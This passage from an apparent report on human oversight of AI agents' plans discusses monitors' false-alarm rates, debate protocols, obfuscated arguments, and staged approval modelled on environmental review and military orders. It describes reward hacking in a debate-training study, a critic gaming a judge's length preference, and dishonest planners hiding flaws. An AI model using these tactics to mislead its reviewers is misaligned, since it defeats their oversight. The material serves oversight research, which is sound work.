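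The models also had trouble with long records. Across three of them, the average share of sessions with relevant evidence fell from 67% in the shortest third to 42% in the longest third. Longer sessions may also contain harder decisions, so length may not be the only cause.

The scores probably understate what monitors can do. A model got credit only for the decision that the user later complained about, even if it named another serious one. Other language models did much of the grading, and newer monitors may do better.

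False alarms may be a bigger obstacle. The researchers gave three models 50 sessions that contained a decision worth raising and 50 that didn't:

| Monitor | Flagged when it should have (raw record → grouped record) | Flagged when it shouldn't have (raw record → grouped record) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% → 94% | 88% → 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% → 58% | 40% → 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% → 54% | 36% → 16% |

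GPT-5.6 Luna flagged nearly everything, so its warnings carried almost no information. GLM-5.3 was the most selective, but even its warnings would often be wrong if serious decisions were rare. If one session in 20 contained a serious decision, then in 1,000 sessions GLM-5.3 would flag 27 of the 50 with serious decisions and 152 without, so only 15% of its warnings would be correct.

Sun and colleagues also ran OpenAI's Codex on five research tasks, with and without their evidence tools and a set of review questions. In one task, the plan called for the best classifier setting but didn't specify whether accuracy or recall (the share of true cases found) mattered more. One setting had 70% accuracy and found every true case, while the other had 80% accuracy but found only a third of them. On its own, Codex chose the second setting and explained its assumption afterwards. With the review questions,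 it asked the user before choosing.

Each version ran only once per task, and the researchers picked tasks based on known problems, so these results can't show how often the tools help. But Codex was reviewing its own work, with no separate monitor. At least in this case, the planner could recognise the choice and raise it in time, and needed only a prompt to look for it.

### Debate as a guided drill-down

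A monitor's warning may be wrong, and the reviewer may not be able to tell. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, propose having a second AI system argue back. Two agents take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks a winner. Only one can win, so each has a reason to show the judge whatever most damages the other's case. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say has to be tested in each setting.

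The full case for an answer is like a tree, in which each claim rests on several others. A debate follows one branch down to something the judge can check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from code review:

1. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The author traces the function step by step to show that the value is right.
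3. The critic objects to one step, which uses a software library, and says the library doesn't work that way.
4. The author cites the library's documentation.
5. The critic replies that the company runs a different version from the one in the documentation.

The judge now has to check only a version number and doesn't need to understand the rest of the code.

When a plan has many steps, the debaters can find an error by repeatedly halving the sequence. For a plan with 600 commands, the planner states what will be true after command 300 and after command 600. If the final claim is false, the critic says which half contains the error, and the planner then makes a claim about the middle of that half. Ten rounds are enough to get from 600 commands to one, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. This method works only if each command has a predictable result.

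Debate can also show a reviewer separate steps together. A critic that has found the backup fault can quote steps 22 and 26 side by side, while a reviewer who opens one step at a time might never compare them.

Irving and colleagues tested the idea with a simple image program as the judge, which had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. When two competing agents chose the pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. The agents could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't change them. Debates about plans need the same protection, so the commands debaters quote should come directly from the file the executor will run.

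### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate can fail when the critic knows that a conclusion is wrong but can't find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people on physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often cause this with a long argument containing a few well-hidden errors. They call it the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a huge number known to be the product of smaller primes, though nobody has published them. A dishonest debater argues that it has no prime factors by picking a number X and claiming that there are none below X and none above it. One of those claims must be false, but an honest opponent can't tell which without finding a factor. The opponent can say only that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest critic could say the same about a correct argument.

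A reviewer could face this problem with the database plan. Suppose the planner defends each of the 600 commands, and the critic says that plans like this one usually lose data but can't point to a faulty command. The reviewer can't tell whether the critic has good grounds or is just being obstructive. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a large argument only if random checks would expose an error in it, either because the argument is small enough or because it would take many errors to make it wrong.

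Brown-Cohen and colleagues tried to solve this by changing the critic's job. Their critic, the estimator, no longer has to find a flaw. It only assigns a probability to each of the claims supporting the planner's argument. The planner must then pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither side can find a mistake, the estimator wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest planner without needing much more computing power. (They corrected an error in the main theorem in a July 2026 revision.)

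The drawback is that some correct arguments also lose. The estimator can defeat an argument by assigning slightly low probabilities to many of its supporting claims, so an honest planner needs an argument that still holds when those probabilities change slightly.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, build this requirement into a simpler method. The critic either picks a supporting claim to check or shows that the whole argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case the planner loses. Suppose a claim is true if most published papers support it, and the planner says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support it, so the planner must be lying about at least a sixth of all the papers. A critic who picks at random from the papers said to support the claim has at least a (1/6) ÷ (2/3), or 1 in 4, chance of finding a lie. Ten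 picks would find at least one lie about 94% of the time.

But if the debater claims that 50 of 99 papers support the conclusion, being wrong about one of those papers is enough to reverse the conclusion. The critic would have to check all 50, and can object to the argument for that reason.

The claim "all 600 commands are harmless" has the same weakness, because a single bad command makes it false. Under these rules, a planner that relied on this claim would lose even if it were true. It would do better to change the plan. Suppose the company keeps three separate copies of its records, and the planner claims that each of the three will survive the move. The statement "at least one copy will survive" is then false only if all three claims are false, so checking any one would expose the lie.

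Li and colleagues also prove that no method that learns about claims only by asking for human judgments can do much better. Software that reads the access setting in every command doesn't have this limit, so it is better for finding command 162.

The method becomes less effective when claims must be broken down over several rounds. If the critic has a 1 in 4 chance of choosing well in each round, the chance of choosing well in all three rounds of a three-round debate is 1 in 64. The debaters can repeat the debate to compensate, but a person has to judge the result each time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures this work by counting how many bits of the transcript the judge has to inspect. It finds that very few can be enough, even for complex tasks, though this is a mathematical result that assumes ideal debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes.

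### Debate with real judges

People seem to benefit from hearing both sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people in total. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, read an argument about it by AI systems, and chose again. The researchers designed the questions so that about half the participants would start with the wrong general idea.

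After a debate, the judges' share of correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was false half the time, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. The debate result is encouraging, but the judges were still wrong 42.4% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

An agent that asks for approval of its own plan is in the position of the single adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes this similarity and reports that, in earlier experiments with human advisers, many of the judges' errors happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. But these experiments assign the adviser a false answer half the time, so a planner that is usually right would mislead people less often.

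Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI model is riskier. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop may have been due to chance.

Debate may also affect how planners learn to behave. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems by rewarding it when a weaker model, the judge, accepted its solutions. After a while, the model learned to get more solutions accepted even though fewer of them were correct. When the researchers added a critic that argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

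The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, its objections grew longer until it won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers fixed this by limiting objections to 150 words, but a short limit can stop a critic from explaining a subtle fault.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies how honest debaters could still cause harm through what they choose to disclose. Debate is also still mostly a research idea. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI lab using this kind of method in production.

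### Dividing up the choice

A company could divide the choice among several parties. The company would set the questions every plan must answer, such as who can read the data and what the agent will delete, so that the planner can't choose which subjects its summary covers. The planner, which has the most information about the plan, would answer the questions and cite the commands that support each answer. A critic would read all 600 commands and write up to 150 words of objections, and the planner could reply. The reviewer would read the exchange, open the disputed commands and perhaps a few others at random, and decide whether to approve the plan.

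For the database plan, the critic would need only two sentences: "Step 22 deletes the last backups, but the agent doesn't check the new copy until step 26. Command 162 lets anyone with the link read the customer records." The reviewer could confirm both by looking at two steps and one command.

Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement on plans with planted faults. It would work less well if the critic and the planner were the same model, since they would probably overlook the same things. The company could use a different model as the critic and regularly give it plans with known faults. Reviewers should see the results of those tests, because "no objections" is reassuring only if the critic usually finds the faults.

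## Can approval be given in stages?

In staged approval, the reviewer accepts the broad plan first, then sees each part in detail just before the agent carries it out. This postpones decisions that depend on earlier results. In the database move, the clean-up is safe only if the new copy matches the old one, which nobody knows before the move begins. A reviewer reading all 600 commands at that point can judge only what the agent expects to happen.

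### The database move in four decisions

| When the agent asks | What the reviewer sees | What approval allows |
|---|---|---|
| Before any work | The five phases, and a list of actions that will need separate approval | Preparing the new host |
| Before phase 2 | The steps for moving the data, and every command that changes who can read it | Moving the data |
| Before phase 3 | How long the applications will be offline, and how to switch them back | Switching the applications over |
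| Before phase 4 | The result of the check on the new copy, and a list of everything the agent will delete | Cleaning up and handing over |

Waiting helps most with the last decision. At the start, the reviewer could rely only on a prediction that the new copy would be sound. By phase 4, the copy exists, and the agent can report that both databases hold, say, 2,140,316 records and that all of them match.

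The agent must wait until the new copy has passed its check before requesting the clean-up. Reaching the end of phase 3 isn't enough, because the original plan leaves the check until phase 5. Requiring a pass first makes the agent move the check forward, which removes the backup fault.

Each phase has 120 commands, so reading them all takes about 18 minutes per phase instead of an hour and a half in one sitting. The total stays about the same. Staging avoids some rereading when the agent has to rewrite a later phase because of something it learned in an earlier one, but this saves only one phase of rereading on average, even if each of the four later phases has a one in four chance of changing. Staging helps mainly by giving the reviewer better information, and secondarily by dividing the reading into smaller portions.

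### Broad studies and narrow ones

The US government has long reviewed large projects in stages. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, federal agencies must study the environmental effects of their major decisions. An agency can study a whole programme first and then rely on that work in later, narrower studies, a practice called tiering. In 2012, for example, the Bureau of Land Management finished a study of solar power across six southwestern states, which later studies of individual solar farms could build on.

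Congress added rules for this in 2023. Under the U.S. Code as of March 2026, an agency could rely on a programme-level study for five years without reviewing it again, unless there were substantial new circumstances or information about harmful effects. After five years, it had to re-evaluate the analysis and any underlying assumption. The rule covered only programme studies that people could challenge in court. A reviewer of an agent's plan should likewise have a real chance to object to the broad plan before later stages rely on it.

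The same amendments limit an impact statement to 150 pages, or 300 if the project is extraordinarily complex, and limit an assessment to 75 pages. They also let a project's sponsor write the study, much as an agent describes its own plan. The agency must still evaluate the study independently and take responsibility for its contents.

Regulations from 1978 already said that environmental impact statements should "normally" stay within limits of 150 and 300 pages, but agencies mostly exceeded them. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2018)* (2020) examined 656 final statements and found a median length of 447 pages and an average of 661. Only 7% had 150 pages or fewer. Comparing these figures with the limits is a little unfair, because they include material that the limits didn't cover, such as lists of preparers. For 2018, the Council also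 counted the main text alone, which was within 150 pages in 19% of statements and within 300 in 51%.

Appendices added another 1,042 pages on average, and they don't count towards the limits under the 2023 rules either. In The Smokey Wire's *Dan Farber Weighs in on NEPA Permitting Reform* (2023), the law professor Dan Farber calls the page limit "meaningless" because the extra material will end up in appendices. Some agencies have since restricted what an appendix may contain, according to the law firm Van Ness Feldman. An agent with a 30-line limit could similarly move its awkward details into a linked file.

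A broad study can also be long. The longest statements in the Council's data, averaging 5,654 pages, came from the agency building a national communications network for emergency services, and were programme-level studies of whole regions. If the first stage tries to answer every question a later stage might raise, the reviewer gets the long document that staging was supposed to avoid.

The Council on Environmental Quality withdrew the regulations behind all this effective April 11, 2025 (Scarlett, *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act*, 2025), and made the withdrawal final on January 8, 2026 (Council on Environmental Quality, *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations*, 2026). Agencies now follow the statute and their own procedures. These may change again, because President Trump signed a broad permitting law on December 3, 2026, which the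 White House describes as a way to get faster permits (*President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026).

### When nobody looks at the whole project

An agency can also misuse stages by dividing a project so that every piece looks minor and nobody examines the total effect. Lawyers call this segmentation. In *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), the US Forest Service wanted to build a road through a forest in Idaho to reach timber. It studied the road by itself, found no significant effect, and planned to study the timber sales later. A federal appeals court required the agency to consider both together, because the sales couldn't happen without the road and nobody would have built the road without the sales.

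The 1978 regulations had a similar rule for connected actions and barred agencies from avoiding a full study by breaking a project into small parts. The protection is weaker now. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court held that an agency reviewing an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of a Utah basin didn't have to study the drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. In the guidance, Scarlett interprets the decision to mean that agencies needn't analyse other projects that are separate in time or place. Van Ness Feldman reports that new agency procedures define connected actions more narrowly and no longer treat cumulative effects as a separate category.

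For agencies, a serious argument for the narrower approach is that a review may never finish if it has to trace every consequence of every related project. The study of that one railway had already run to some 3,600 pages. The argument hardly applies to an agent's plan, because a single agent carries out all the stages for the same company and has already worked out roughly what each will involve, so adding up their effects takes little effort.

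The database plan could easily go wrong this way. Suppose the reviewer would accept up to an hour of downtime for the online shop, and each of the five phases takes it offline for 50 minutes. A reviewer who considers each phase separately will approve all five, and the shop will be offline for more than four hours in total. The agent could prevent this by showing a running total of downtime with each request, including its forecast for the remaining phases.

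Highway planners test where to divide a project by asking whether each section would be worth building even if the government never built the next one, and whether it would leave open the alternatives for the rest. By this test, a stage of approval could end after phase 2, because the company would have a second copy of its records and a working old system. A stage could also end after phase 3, since the old system is still intact. The original plan fails the test at the end of phase 4 because of the late check, so a reviewer of that plan should see phases 4 and 5 together.

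### Orders that leave out the method

Armies also approve plans in broad terms and leave the detail for later. A US Army operation order has five paragraphs covering the situation, the mission, how the force will carry it out, supplies, and command and communications. Details on subjects such as intelligence or engineering go into annexes, so a company commander can read the few pages meant for everyone and then the annex for their unit.

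The most important part is the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and intended outcome. If the situation changes, subordinates can depart from their original tasks to achieve that intent. They still have limits, such as boundaries between units and rules on when to open fire, and the commander reserves some decisions. The commander also lists in advance the information that subordinates must report to headquarters at once because a decision depends on it.

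For the database, an intent might read: "Get the customer records off the old host by June 30 without interrupting sales for more than an hour in total. Keep a checked copy or a readable backup at all times, and let nobody outside the company read the records. Choose the method yourself, but ask before you delete anything." This is about as long as the list of five phases but covers more of what matters. In an army, the intent comes from the person giving the order. Here the reviewer should write it, or at least correct it, because an agent that writes both the goal and the plan can make any plan appear to fit the goal.

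This freedom depends on competence, mutual trust and shared understanding, which the Army's manual on the subject, *ADP 6-0* (2019), lists among its principles. Officers build these up over years of common training and exercises, in which they learn what a phrase such as "secure the bridge" normally means and what their commander would never accept. Commanders still check that subordinates have understood. Subordinates explain an order back after receiving it, and their later briefing on how they intend to carry it out is a form of staged approval.

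An agent can know more about databases than anyone in the company and still not know that the head of sales runs a report from the old host every Friday. It may also start each job with no memory of the last one. The company can write such facts down and have the agent explain its method before each phase, as an officer would. It can also give more freedom to an agent that has done many similar jobs well, though a good record with one model is much weaker evidence about its replacement. A good explanation from an agent is also weaker evidence than one from an officer whom the commander has watched on exercises, because agents don't always follow their plans.

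### Refusing gets harder

By the later stages, the company has already spent time and money on the plan. Suppose the move will save the company 100 hours of work, but only once the agent closes the old hosting account. Phases 1 to 3 take 60 hours, and the remaining work takes 10. Just before phase 4, the reviewer learns that an old payroll program runs on that account and that replacing the program will take 80 hours.

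- If the reviewer had known at the start: 100 − 60 − 10 − 80 = −50 hours, so they should reject the plan.
- Before phase 4: 100 − 10 − 80 = 10 hours, so they should approve the rest.

Both decisions are correct when the reviewer makes them. The 60 hours can't be recovered, so finishing is now the better choice, even though the company would have been better off never starting. The court in *Thomas v. Peterson* was likewise concerned that the road, once built, would tip the later decision towards logging, even if the two together would have looked like a bad idea.

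People also tend to continue projects they should stop. In a 1985 experiment, the psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people to imagine running an aircraft company that was considering a new plane as a rival began selling a better one. When the project was already 90% complete, 85% of people chose to spend the remaining money on it, but only 17% chose to spend the same sum when the company hadn't started. A reviewer who has approved three phases may feel a similar pull, and may also be embarrassed to reverse their own decisions.

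Some of this is avoidable. The agent could have started by listing every program on the old host, which would have revealed the payroll problem in a few minutes. Early stages should also leave later choices open. The 1978 regulations barred agencies from taking steps that would limit their alternatives while a study was under way. Similarly, the agent shouldn't give notice on the old hosting contract on the first day just to save a month's fee. A company could also ask somebody new to approve the irreversible phases. That person would have no earlier decisions to defend, but would know less about what had happened so far.

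Full review at the start is still better for some plans. Pausing a ten-minute job four times makes little sense, and if the first phase does something permanent, postponing part of the review doesn't help. For a longer job, the company can have a critic or a program check the complete plan for interactions before work begins, then have people approve the phases one at a time.

### What should reopen an approval?

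Between stages, the agent relies on approvals it already has, and some events should end that reliance.

| Event | Example | What the reviewer should look at again |
|---|---|---|
| The goal changes | The company decides to move its supplier records too | The whole plan |
| The next action is irreversible | The agent is about to delete the backups | That action, and whatever makes it safe |
| An assumption fails | The new host has half the expected disk space | Every later phase that depends on it |
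| A total passes its limit | The shop has been offline for more than an hour altogether | All the remaining phases |
| Too much time passes | The approval is two weeks old | The assumptions, then the plan if any have changed |

An irreversible action needs a new decision even when everything has gone as expected, because that decision is the last chance to refuse. Like the deletions, Command 162 is irreversible, because removing the folder later ends access but can't take back copies that strangers have already made.

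A failed assumption can reopen an approval only if somebody notices the failure, so the agent should write down its assumptions at the start in a form that software can check, such as "the new host has at least two terabytes free". It will miss some assumptions, and the time limit, like the five-year rule for programme studies, is a crude protection against changes nobody thought to watch for.

The same list can do harm if the agent applies it too readily. If the agent stops whenever a command gives an unexpected result, and 5% of the 600 commands do, it will stop 30 times. If the reviewer takes 20 minutes to answer each time, the move will take ten hours longer. Nearly all the surprises will be harmless, so approval fatigue will probably set in before the one that matters. The statute avoids this with the word "substantial", which works for agencies because they have lawyers to interpret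 it, but an agent needs a more exact rule. It could ask again only when a surprise affects something the reviewer relied on, such as which copies exist or who can read them, and log the rest.

Stopping can also be dangerous. Step 7 pauses changes to the old database, so the shop may be unable to take orders while the agent waits for an answer in the middle of phase 2. If an assumption fails at that point, the agent should turn changes back on and discard the partial copy before asking. The reviewer can approve this rollback along with the phase.
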